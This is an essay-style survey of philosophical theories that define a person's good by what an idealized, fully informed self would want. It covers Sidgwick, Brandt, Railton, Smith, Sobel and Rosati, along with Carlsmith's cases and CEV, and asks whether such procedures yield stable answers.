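# How Much Idealized Accounts of Value Depend on the Way People Are Idealized

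## What it means to define value by what an idealized person would want

On an idealized account of value, a person's good depends on what that person would want, or would advise, if they knew more or thought better. Philosophers have defended versions of this idea since the nineteenth century, mostly as accounts of well-being (what makes a life go well for the person living it) and sometimes as accounts of reasons for action or of morality. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

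The imagined improvement is called the idealization procedure, and the person it produces is called the idealized self. No one has observed an idealized self, so a theorist has to describe the procedure and infer its result. The worry is that small choices in the description, such as which facts to include or at what point in a person's life to begin, might change that result.

### Why actual desires are not enough

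The simplest way to tie value to a person's attitudes is to hold that whatever she wants is good for her. An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, gives a counterexample. Someone wants to drink from the glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach, so getting what she wants would be a disaster for her.

People can also fail to want what would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a man who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, though he would love it. Eating some would still benefit him. The natural fix for both problems is to say that something is good for a person if she would want it once she knew the relevant facts.

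The bleach case makes this repair look easier than it is. The drinker wants water throughout, and information only corrects her choice of means. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists eight cases that draw people to idealization, and by his count only one is plainly of this kind. In another, Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, knowing that giving the money to a malaria charity instead would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate the money. Idealizing Denny this way changes how much he cares about a fact he already knows, and it is much less obvious that there is a single correct amount of vividness to give him.

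### Five formulations

The classic statement comes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He observes that people want things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, and that even harmless things may disappoint them once they have them. He concludes that what a person desires is only their apparent good, and that the desirable is what they would desire if they thought they could get it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

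That definition still covers one object at a time, apart from its consequences. For a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick tries adding foreknowledge of the consequences, but finds that this is not enough because some conduct changes what people want. A man might sink into the life of a contented pig and never regret it. So Sidgwick defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of every course open to him. The word "now" means that a way of life can't be justified by the corrupted desires it later produces, but also that a man's good may depend on when the question is asked.

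Sidgwick grants that the formula is intelligible and admissible, and that it consists entirely of actual or hypothetical facts, with no implicit judgment of value. But he does not adopt it. He thinks it is closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which is a normative condition.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. He starts with principles of rational choice, such as preferring the more inclusive plan: if a traveller can do in Paris everything she wants to do in Rome, and other things besides, she should go to Paris. Such principles usually leave several plans, which Rawls calls a maximal class. Each is better than every plan outside the class, but none is better than another inside it. A person's good is the plan he would choose from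 this class with full deliberative rationality, meaning fully aware of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. In a footnote Rawls assumes "for simplicity" that there is exactly one such plan, but he does not argue that a fully informed person would always end up with one. Much of the later debate is about what to say if she would not.

Richard Brandt's 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* was far more specific about how the information should reach the person. He called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person brings relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Desires are rational if they would survive this process or arise from it. Brandt excludes anything that might introduce someone else's values: the prestige of a therapist, evaluative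 language, rewards and punishments, even artificially induced relaxation. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), he also limits the information to propositions accepted by the science of the person's day, whatever publicly accessible evidence supports, and logic. On this account, someone's good could differ between 1900 and 2000 merely because the science had changed.

Some desires take hold so early and so firmly that no amount of information shifts them, and Brandt's definition also counts these as rational. Brandt accepted this consequence, but Sennett finds it intolerable. Sennett's example is a compulsive eater who knows exactly what the habit is doing to him.

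The economist John Harsanyi (1982) described a person's rational wants as what he would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned carefully, and had the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The last condition seems to conflict with Brandt's. If a sedative helps an anxious man choose well, Harsanyi's definition allows it but Brandt's does not.

Peter Railton (1986) changed the structure by distinguishing two selves, an idealized self who does the wanting and the actual self for whom it wants things. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself *to want* if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and without cognitive error or lapses in instrumental rationality (the matching of means to ends).

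Sobel counts R. M. Hare, David Gauthier, James Griffin and Shelly Kagan among the others who developed or endorsed accounts of this kind. Loeb (1995) notes that such theories have held up well against many clever counterexamples, and attributes this partly to their intuitive appeal.

### From wanting to advising

Railton's second "want" solves a problem that crazy88's essay illustrates with a trip to the cinema. A woman wants to see a film but does not know when it starts, so it would be good for her to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so it has no desire to look them up. If her good were whatever the informed self wants for itself, looking up the times would not be good for her. The same problem arises whenever something is good for a person *because* she is ignorant or limited, which includes much of ordinary life, such as asking for directions, getting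 a second opinion, or keeping a diary.

The remedy is to ask the idealized self for advice. It knows that the actual woman doesn't know the times, so it would want her to check them. Rosati (1995) named views of this type Ideal Advisor theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. In a review of that article, Norlin (1995) puts the question behind them in everyday terms: what would my fully informed self have me pursue?

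A theorist who appeals to an advisor must decide how much of its knowledge the advisor may pass on, and versions of the theory can differ on this. If the advisor could tell her that the film starts at eight, for example, she would not need to look anything up. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, distinguishes four readings of Railton's formula and argues that three are inadequate. He reasons that the informed self cannot want the actual self to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so its recommendations are limited by the information it could reliably convey.

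### Defining value and discovering it

Two people could agree on every detail of a procedure for idealizing a person and still disagree about how the idealized self's attitudes relate to value. One thinks those attitudes make things valuable, while the other thinks they are good evidence of what is valuable regardless of them.

Carlsmith's definition of idealizing subjectivism belongs to the first camp. Under this definition, something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure. Without "and because", the definition would also cover someone who believes in objective values and thinks full information would let anybody see them. Sobel likewise says that for subjectivists the relevant desires ground a person's good and do not merely track it.

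The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that this leaves subjectivists without a good reason to idealize. As Sobel reports it, Enoch compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. People keep a watch charged and clean because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no point in changing the battery. Similarly, improving somebody's desires makes sense if there is an independent good for them to detect, and subjectivists deny that there is one.

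Sobel replies that information lets a person respond to the option as it really is, and that this is reason enough for a subjectivist to want people to be informed. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavours and varies the order of tasting, and needs no view about which flavour ought to win. This seems a fair answer to the charge that idealizers are rigging the result, but it is less reassuring about whether the result is stable. The tester treats order as a nuisance because she assumes that the taster already has a favourite. It is much harder to say whether people have settled favourites among whole lives or moral outlooks.

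According to crazy88's essay, CEV is a way to discover what people value, not to define value. Philosophers who define value by a procedure need it to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while an AI that uses a procedure to learn what people value needs only reasonable accuracy. If two versions of a procedure for discovering value disagree, at least one is wrong, and the remedy is a better procedure or an average of several. If two equally good versions of a procedure that defines value disagree, no further fact makes either one wrong.

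Reflective equilibrium, a term associated with Rawls, can play either role. It is the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, thinks it permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. These three views are inconsistent, so he has to give one up. Giovanni would drop the claim that there is no difference. Someone else might keep it, conclude that buying the suit is wrong, and also reach an equilibrium.

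### The procedure as a function

It helps to write the whole thing as a function. Let V be a person's values on reflection, that is, the values she would hold after the procedure:

V = F(p, t, i, o, r)

The inputs are these.

- **p, the person.** Her existing desires, habits and capacities, including any that information cannot shift.
- **t, the starting moment.** Sidgwick says "now". A person at twenty and the same person at sixty may bring different desires to the same facts.
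- **i, the information and the form in which it is conveyed.** "Full information" might mean everything there is to know or, as Norlin points out, everything that this person is capable of knowing. Brandt asks for vivid and repeated presentation, and a single dry reading of the same facts might leave Denny with his piano.
- **o, the order** in which facts, arguments and experiences arrive. None of the five formulations above specifies one.
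- **r, the rule for resolving conflicts**, whether among a person's own judgments, as with Giovanni, or among several idealized versions of her.

*Sensitivity* is the degree to which V changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. In Carlsmith's example, a novel that contains no falsehoods would turn a certain altruist into an egoist, so her values on reflection depend on whether the reading list includes it. A crude measure of sensitivity would be the number of pairs of options that the two resulting selves rank differently. Subjectivists expect different people to have different goods, so variation with p is mostly not a problem for them, but variation with the other four inputs is more troubling.

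*Underdetermination* occurs when several procedures qualify equally well but give different results. Suppose a man would come to rank machine-made bliss above everything else only if he spent time in a bliss machine, and the theory doesn't settle whether becoming informed includes time in the machine. He then has two sets of values on reflection, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. A theory could be extremely sensitive to the starting moment without being underdetermined, provided it had a good reason to pick one moment.

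*Path dependence* is sensitivity to o, meaning that where a person's reflection ends up varies with the order in which she encounters things. In the ice-cream test, lemon might win if the taster tries it first but lose if she tries it right after peppermint.

The fragility of value is a separate thesis that is easy to confuse with sensitivity, underdetermination and path dependence. Those three concern whether changing the procedure for idealizing people changes the values it arrives at. Fragility holds that a future strongly optimized for slightly wrong values would lose most of what matters, on the grounds that good futures depend on many values at once and leaving out even one could ruin the result. This could be true even if everyone's values on reflection were perfectly stable.

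## The case that careful idealization gives stable answers

According to Loeb, much of the appeal of idealized accounts comes from two intuitions. The first is that a person's good must connect with what moves her. It would be odd to tell someone that opera is a large part of her good if no amount of exposure would make her care about it. The second is that informed motives are a better guide than uninformed ones, since people often regret what they wanted once they learn what it is like. Together, these intuitions suggest starting with a person's own desires and correcting them with facts.

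This also gives defenders a reason to expect stable answers. If the procedure uses only the person's psychology and the facts, the theorist's choices can do little to affect the result. Railton, Brandt and the philosopher Michael Smith develop this idea in quite different ways.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would unsettle his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's idealized self. Asked what he would want to want in Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus chooses clear fluids.

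Lonnie-Plus bases his wishes on facts about Lonnie, including which drinks Lonnie finds distasteful, which tastes he could acquire, and what further dehydration would do to him. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis* of Lonnie's interest. Railton holds that these facts, not Lonnie-Plus's wishes, make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie. He compares this to an ideally informed person who assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample. That person settles on one fifth because of the laws of physics and the state of the sample, and the judgment does not determine the probability.

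If the facts determine the advice, any adviser who knows them should recommend the same drink. Lonnie reaches the same answer without being idealized. He drinks milk and feels worse, then sees a sign for 7-Up and tries that instead. He drinks more that night because the taste consoles him, and wakes up feeling much better. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. If the story is realistic, blind trial and error and perfect knowledge lead to the same answer, which is a good sign that the answer doesn't depend on the procedure. Railton thinks this kind of learning is common, because creatures that could not learn to want what they need would not have survived long. He predicts the most agreement about what is desirable where people are most alike and where trial and error works well, though he does not claim to have confirmed this.

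Lonnie's case is unusually easy, however. He wants comfort as well as relief, and Railton says rehydrating would help with his homesickness too. If the milk instead consoled him but prolonged the illness, Lonnie-Plus would have to decide how many hours of nausea the consolation was worth, and facts about digestion would not settle that. Railton does extend the mechanism to harder choices, such as that of a student who expects to become a mathematician but finds, after taking courses in mathematics and philosophy, that philosophy suits him better. But he grants that the mechanism is less reliable when an interest is less directly linked to the effects of frustrating it.

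Railton discusses the stability problem in a footnote. If Lonnie-Plus found several options equally appealing, Lonnie would have more than one best option, which doesn't trouble Railton. He is more concerned about whether the description of the informed self, together with human psychology, is definite enough to determine what that self would want.

Railton suggests two ways to begin an answer. One starts with small changes, whose effects we can predict with confidence. For example, we are confident that Lonnie would stop wanting to act on his desire for milk if he learned what it would do to him. A large change in belief can be broken into a sequence of small ones, so perhaps we could extrapolate to full information. This works only if the "order of change is not in the end significant", which he admits is a big "if".

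The other argument relies on the way beliefs and desires vary together. People who want different careers or lifestyles tend to have different beliefs, and as people's beliefs become more similar, so do their desires. Specifying everything someone believes might therefore come close to fixing what they want. This seems like weaker support, because people who share beliefs have often had similar upbringings, and the upbringing could explain the shared desires.

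Railton also warns that giving someone all this information may disturb the desires the theorist hopes to measure. He thinks we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for this. A defender of stability could use this to dismiss some differences between informed selves as measurement error. In Lonnie's case, how he feels the next morning provides an independent check. It is much less clear what the check would be for someone choosing between a religious life and a secular one.

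### Why some desires would survive Brandt's test

Brandt's reasons for expecting definite answers came from the psychology of learning. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a person undergoing cognitive psychotherapy is alert and has no doubt that the information is true.

Brandt thought that people acquire many of their desires by association. When something neutral repeatedly appears alongside something pleasant, it becomes attractive too, and the attraction spreads to whatever resembles it. The liking fades if the pleasant thing stops accompanying it, and a person can shrink a liking that has spread too far by reminding herself how the original differs from things that merely look like it. Repeatedly bringing the facts to mind should therefore weaken a desire that rests on a mistake or an accidental pairing, while a desire for something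 the person really enjoys should survive because the facts keep supporting it.

In an example from *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a twenty-year-old knows that at sixty he will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away to worry him much. In cognitive psychotherapy, he would dwell on what he already knows until he no longer wanted to start smoking. This would benefit his older self even if he never acquired a separate desire to protect that self.

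The repetition should also make Brandt's account less sensitive to the order in which the person encounters facts. If a fact first comes up at a bad moment, she will encounter it again later. But order may still matter, since her first encounters may change how she responds to later ones.

Brandt saw that his theory of extinction might count too many desires as irrational. If a desire is irrational whenever repeated reminders could *conceivably* weaken it, then almost every learned desire is irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. A more sensible test would count a desire as irrational only if such reminders *would actually* weaken it. This test might well have a definite answer for each person, but nobody could find it by reflection alone.

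Loeb argues that accounts of this type can satisfy either the intuition about motives or the intuition about knowledge, but not both. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary of the argument, Brandt's account stays close to the person's own motives but leaves out relevant information that she could not take in. Railton's account includes all the relevant information, but it relies on the desires of a "souped-up" self, and it is unclear why those should move the ordinary self. Railton thinks they usually would. He expects that someone vividly convinced that she would not want a thing if fully informed would feel that this counted against pursuing it, even if she still wanted it.

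Loeb's dilemma makes it harder to get stable answers just by adding information. If two versions of a person disagree because each knows only some of the relevant facts, the obvious remedy is to give both more information. But the more information they need, the less they resemble the person whose good is in question.

### Smith's argument for convergence

Railton expects similar people to have similar goods, but does not expect one kind of life to suit everyone. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith defended a much stronger claim, that if there are any normative reasons, everyone who was fully rational would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. A person's tastes can be part of her circumstances, so people with different tastes can have reason to drink different things. But if Smith is right, the starting desires that make up p, the first input to V = F(p, t, i, o, r),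 matter only in this way.

In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (2009) claims an analytic connection (one that follows from the meanings of the terms) between an act's being desirable in certain circumstances and the agent's wanting to do it in those circumstances if she were fully rational. He also holds, in a passage that *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* quotes, that only an act's circumstances determine whether it is right. The same act in the same circumstances therefore can't be right for one person and wrong for another. So if rightness depends on what fully rational people would want, either they would all want the same thing or there are no moral facts of the kind people take themselves to be arguing about.

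This argument shows only what would have to be true for such facts to exist, so someone could accept it and still conclude that there are none. Smith needs a further reason to expect rational people to converge. Full information is unlikely to be enough to make them converge. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's reasons depend on the desires they start with, as corrected by deliberation, so people who start with different desires can end up with different reasons. Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that Smith accepts most of this picture but adds that rational people must also make their desires systematically justifiable.

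To do this, a person asks whether some more general desire would unify and justify her specific ones. Suppose she wants to help her sister, a neighbour and a colleague through illnesses. A general desire to relieve suffering would make sense of all three desires, but it would also extend to strangers she had never cared about. In this way deliberation can produce new intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) and remove old ones that don't fit. Smith hoped that this process would lead people who start with different desires to agree. He pointed to past disagreements, such as the one over slavery, that once looked permanent but that moral argument had helped to overcome.

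That history is some evidence, but moral argument was only one of the forces that ended slavery, and surveys show that professional philosophers still disagree about basic moral questions. Hills objects that rational deliberation does not require people to make their desires systematic. Even if it did, it is hard to see why everyone would end up with the same system, since a complete egoist and a complete altruist could each have coherent desires.

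In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now argues that his earlier book was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism, and that a more promising answer lies in the metaphysics of agency, meaning what it is to be an agent. A standard drawn from agency could apply to people whatever they wanted, so it might still support convergence. But the argument would no longer depend on how coherent a person's desires are.

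### Eight people who seem to be making a mistake

*On the limits of idealized values* describes eight cases that make a useful test, because an idealizer would like to say that every character in them is, or could be, in error. In the simplest, Alfred wants his new puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is really a simple, non-conscious robot made by mischievous aliens, and if Alfred knew this, he would no longer care about Doggo in this way.

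Suppose that Alfred already has a settled value u(x) for each outcome x, and that act a produces outcome x(a, w) if the world is w. Given his beliefs P, he chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) · u(x(a, w)).

New facts change P but not u. Once Alfred knows everything, P gives all its weight to the actual world w\*, and he chooses the act with the highest u(x(a, w\*)). The order in which he learned the facts makes no difference, because every order ends with the same P. Two fully informed Alfreds could choose differently only if several acts tied for the highest u.

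The proof depends on having u in advance. Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy with "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its design. An engineer could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and intelligent without changing what is in the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, judgments and habits, so idealization has to construct u for them.

Francene shows how much that can leave open. She prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to trade tickets accordingly, so she can lose money going round in a circle. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. But she could break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences:

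| Preference she gives up | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Each order keeps two of Francene's three original preferences, and each puts a different city first. Any two of the orders differ on two of the three pairs of cities. Knowing that she is losing money gives her a reason to change something, but not a reason to change any particular preference. If one preference were much weaker than the others, she could drop it, but she would then be using a rule for resolving conflicts that consistency alone doesn't require.

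Cindy has a similar problem. She tries to maximize average utility, and Carlsmith supposes that she would switch to maximizing total utility if she learned more about the counterintuitive implications of her view. But the total view also has awkward implications, such as that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, much happier one. With full information, Cindy would know the drawbacks of both theories, but that wouldn't settle which drawbacks are worse. Giovanni also has to decide which of his inconsistent judgments about the drowning child and the suit to give up.

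Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she doesn't know that her passion comes from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Carlsmith supposes that she would reject the feeling if she knew. Someone else could learn the same thing and keep the commitment, reasoning that many good commitments start with a friend. Similarly, people would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up elsewhere, and few think this discredits the attachment. Betty therefore needs to know where her desire came from and to have a view about which origins count against a desire.

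Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Most people will think the wish should take priority, and an idealizer might propose that desires about one's desires always should. Carlsmith asks why, since both are just desires. According to Sobel, Smith made a similar complaint in *The Moral Problem*, arguing that accounts which base reasons on desires have no rationale for favouring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. The rule also gives bad results in other cases. A man brought up to be ashamed of his attraction to other men may sincerely wish to be rid of it, and the rule would give priority to that wish. People seem to agree about Harriet mostly because sadism is bad, which a subjectivist can't build into the procedure without assuming part of the answer.

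Denny's case depends on how vividly he should imagine the lives he could save with the money for the piano. He could just as well imagine decades of playing it. There is no obvious common scale for comparing how vividly he imagines each, even though asking for equal vividness sounds fair.

Idealization can give a stable answer even when a person's values conflict. Ernesto, for example, is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He knows this and really doesn't want to do it, but he would want himself to if he could reflect dispassionately. The procedure has to favour his calm self over his terrified one, and Carlsmith asks what justifies that preference. In practice it hardly matters, because almost any reasonable way of weighing a hand against a life favours saving the life. Idealized selves may also agree more widely. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of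 his own possible idealized selves would devote themselves to maximizing helium or eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else.

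## The objection that no one could hold all the information at once

Alfred lacked one fact about his puppy, and Lonnie lacked a few about dehydration. Choosing between whole lives takes far more information, much of it of a different kind. Suppose Ruth, who is thirty, is deciding whether to enter a convent or to marry and have children. She can easily find out what time the nuns get up and what childcare costs. But she most wants to know what each life would be like to live, and Sidgwick's definition requires her to foresee this emotionally as well as intellectually. An idealized Ruth would need such foresight about every life open to her, and several philosophers doubt that any one person could have it.

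### What a description leaves out

Other people can easily correct some mistakes about the future. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. A friend who knows them both could warn her, and she would understand the warning. The man who has never tasted pineapple is harder to help. His friends can tell him that he would love it, and he may believe them, but he still won't know how it tastes.

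The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some of life's biggest decisions resemble the pineapple case. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reconstructs the key part of her argument from two premises. On this reconstruction, a person can know what an experience is like only if she has had it, and she can't estimate the subjective value of what it is like, even roughly, without that knowledge. Ruth has been neither a nun nor a mother, so she can't estimate the value of either experience, and Paul concludes that it would be irrational for her to decide by trying to estimate those values. Both choices may also be what Paul calls personally transformative, changing who Ruth is or what she most cares about.

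Paul's argument is about ordinary people. A theorist who idealizes Ruth can stipulate that she has had the missing experiences, but it is less clear that there is a coherent story about how she came to have them all.

### Reports, serial lives and amnesia

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, looked for an account of how one person could hold all the information at once, and concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable. He argues that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

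The easiest way to inform Ruth is to give her reports that are as detailed and accurate as possible. Sobel objects that experiences may contain information that a person can't get in any other way. A well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates this with colour. Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns a new fact or only gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red. On either view, if Ruth has to be able to imagine convent life before she can tell how much she wants it, reports that don't give her this ability are inadequate.

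On the serial model, the idealized Ruth lives the lives one after another and remembers each as she goes. The claim about bias is a problem for this model. After raising three children and burying a husband, she would not enter the convent in the frame of mind of a thirty-year-old. If her memories affect how the convent strikes her, she isn't experiencing the life that the actual Ruth would lead, and if they have no effect, she might as well not have them while she is there.

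The serial model also makes order important, because she lives only the first life without having experienced any of the others. Three lives can be lived in six orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, and nothing in the idea of full information favours any one order. Brandt's remedy of repetition wouldn't help, because first experiences, such as leaving home for the first time, can't be repeated.

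Sobel considers the amnesia model the most plausible. In this model, the idealized Ruth lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and so on. When she has lived them all, her memories return and she compares them.

Amnesia keeps the lives from affecting each other while she is living them, but she must eventually remember them all together. Sobel points out that suddenly remembering a life from one outlook may be very unlike having lived it from another. As a nun, Ruth believed that God heard her prayers, and this gave the long silences their point. In a different life she was a contented atheist. She can't believe both that God exists and that he doesn't. If she ends up an atheist, she will remember the nun's prayers as years of talking to nobody, and if she ends up a believer, she will remember the atheist's contentment as a kind of blindness. She may recall exactly how each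 life felt, but she has to judge at least one of them from an outlook that would have been foreign to her while she lived it.

It is also hard to say what her final outlook would be. Suppose she recalls ten possible lives, each running from age thirty to eighty. She then has 500 years of memories from them and only 30 from her own past, so it would be surprising if her original tastes still governed her judgment. The order of the lives could also matter again, since if she recalls them one at a time, the early ones may affect how she takes the later ones. If the memories all return at once, it is hard to imagine what attending to them would involve.

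Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. The natural response is to stipulate that an idealized self stays sane, just as it reasons carefully. But a mind that could calmly take in five centuries of conflicting memories might be so unlike Ruth's that its preferences have little bearing on her good. If every version of Ruth similar enough to count would go mad, the stipulation leaves her with no advisor. Nobody can test whether this would happen, so it is hard to put much weight on the worry about insanity. The clash of outlooks seems more serious, because it would remain even if Ruth stayed perfectly calm.

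Loeb raises related but more empirical worries, including that it might take lifetimes to learn enough. A theorist can grant the idealized self unlimited time and memory, but the laws of psychology don't allow any human being to have them, and those laws are also our only basis for predicting what someone would want after learning something. One reply is that psychological laws only describe how one type of brain works. Physics allows other types, so there could still be a fact about what a greatly enhanced Ruth would want. That may be right, but there are many ways to enhance a brain, and what Ruth would want would then depend on which one the theorist had in mind.

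Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's broader diagnosis that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ruth's decision matters to her partly because she will get only one of these lives. Someone who had been through all of them might not see why the choice mattered so much. Murphy likens this to a familiar complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, in which people choose principles while knowing nothing about their own place in society. Critics said that such choosers were too abstract and were cut off from the contexts that make choosing possible. Both Rawls's choosers and Sobel's lack something that ordinary people rely on when they decide, although Rawls's have too little information and Sobel's have too much.

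### Lives that need different kinds of people

Rosati notes that people often think they could evaluate their options if they had enough information about all of them at once. She argues that there may be no point of view from which anyone could have all that information together. This problem would remain even if the idealized self had a perfect memory and were in no danger of going mad.

Norlin (1995) explains her argument by contrasting two choices. Someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream will have the same tastes afterwards, whichever she picks. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. A normal person can't appreciate both lives at once, because she would have to be moved by other people's feelings to appreciate the sympathetic life fully, and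 unmoved by them to appreciate the comfort of the obtuse one.

An advisor could perhaps switch, becoming sympathetic to consider one life and obtuse to consider the other. The difficulty comes when it has to compare them. If it is sympathetic at that moment, it will probably find the obtuse life repellent, and if it is obtuse, it will probably find the sympathetic life exhausting. Rosati thinks that an advisor able to appreciate both would need to be so much of a chameleon that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. (She also argues that a person might not care what such an advisor wanted for her, which is a separate objection.)

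Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the ideal advisor is puzzling to imagine but doesn't show that it is impossible. Ordinary experience partly supports this view. A man who was oblivious to others at twenty and attentive to them at fifty can remember and compare both conditions. Former believers often remember vividly what faith was like, and converts remember what it was like to doubt.

But these people are not much help if we want a stable answer. A convert and a former believer may have had very similar experiences of faith and doubt in opposite orders, and each is likely to favour the side they ended up on. So even if Rosati is wrong and someone can compare the two lives, people who can compare them may still disagree. For an account that needs one verdict about Ruth's good, that disagreement would be nearly as bad as having no qualified judge.

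### The same fact in different forms

Against Brandt's account, Velleman argues that the same fact can move someone differently depending on how she represents it, so being "fully informed" doesn't pick out one set of desires. This problem arises even if no one has to absorb whole lives.

Suppose a disease kills one person in a thousand each year in a country of 60 million. Someone could think of this as a fraction, as 60,000 deaths, or as a stadium full of people who will die within a year. All three represent the same fact, but they could plausibly produce different levels of concern. It would be odd to say that only the person who thinks of the stadium is informed, because the fraction is equally true and more useful for comparing this disease with another.

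Brandt's requirement that representation be *ideally* vivid doesn't settle how Ruth should picture the facts, just as it wouldn't for Denny and his piano. Ruth can picture a toddler screaming in a supermarket or picture reading to the same child at bedtime, and both images could be equally vivid. Requiring her to picture both would still leave open how long she should dwell on each and which should come last. Even if each of ten facts could be represented in only two ways, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to be informed of all ten.

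Most of these differences may not matter. People want to avoid a painful death however one describes it, and experiments can test how much framing and order change other desires. But where a difference does matter, the facts don't determine which representation is right. The input i in V = F(p, t, i, o, r) therefore has to include a way of representing each fact, as well as a list of facts. Which facts belong on the list may also depend on how they are represented, because Brandt counts information as relevant if it would affect the person's desires, and a fact might affect those desires when presented as an image but not as a statistic.

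Loeb also questions Brandt about how the information is presented, and *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* attacks his distinction between desires that reminders would *actually* weaken and desires they only conceivably could weaken. The book objects that what "would" happen under cognitive psychotherapy is itself only conceivable and counterfactual. This objection goes too far, since a dropped cup could conceivably bounce but would actually break. Still, we can say this only if we know roughly how far the cup falls and what it lands on. Brandt's test needs similar detail about how the reminders represent the facts, and Velleman's argument suggests that any choice of detail will be partly arbitrary.

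A defender might say that the best way for Ruth to represent a fact about a possible life is to experience it as she would if she were living that life. This would answer Velleman, but it requires the same experiences that cause problems in Sobel's three models.

### Comparing lives without living them

Some defenders instead deny that Ruth needs the experiences. They think that knowing enough truths about a life is enough to judge it, and that Sobel demands more certainty than we expect from our most reliable everyday judgments. Ruth could learn how nuns of her temperament have fared, what they complain about, and how many leave. Similarly, people who have never had a migraine know that it is worse than a mild headache.

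The migraine example also suggests what is wrong with Paul's argument, which works only if "know what it is like" means the same thing in both premises. Plausibly, nobody can know *exactly* what a migraine is like without having one. But a rough idea is often enough to estimate how bad a migraine would be, and a person can get a rough idea from other people or from novels.

This reply is convincing for many choices, but if Ruth relies on descriptions, she needs some way to choose among them, which is Velleman's problem again. She also has to interpret what the nuns tell her. They may be happy by standards that they acquired in the convent, just as the man in Sidgwick's example might be happy as a contented pig. Ruth can learn from them that she would probably come to like the life, but not whether coming to like it would be an improvement.

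Shemmer argues that an advisor's recommendations are limited by what it could reliably convey, which gives a different reason for doing without the experiences. If lived experience can't be put into words, Ruth's advisor can't pass it on to her, however many lives it has led. It should then recommend only what reports could rationally lead her to want. This makes the amnesia model largely unnecessary, but it also means that some of what the advisor knows about Ruth's possible lives can't improve its advice.

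Another defence keeps the amnesia but gives the idealized Ruth an easier question. When her memories return, she has to say only which life felt better to live, not which she wants. She compares the lives in pairs, giving two points to the one that felt better, or one point to each if she can't tell. Suppose she is sure that life in the convent felt better than life at sea, but can't rank family life against either. The convent gets three points, family life two and the sea one. If every life has a definite place on a single scale of felt satisfaction, careful judges should agree fairly well.

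However, they would agree because there is something independent for them to measure, and this changes the theory. What is good for Ruth now depends on how her lives feel, and her idealized self is only a way of finding that out. How satisfying a life is can differ greatly from how much an informed person would want it. A life as a serial killer might be the most satisfying one available to someone, but most people would not want that life even if they knew it would satisfy them most.

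### Yudkowsky's heroin example

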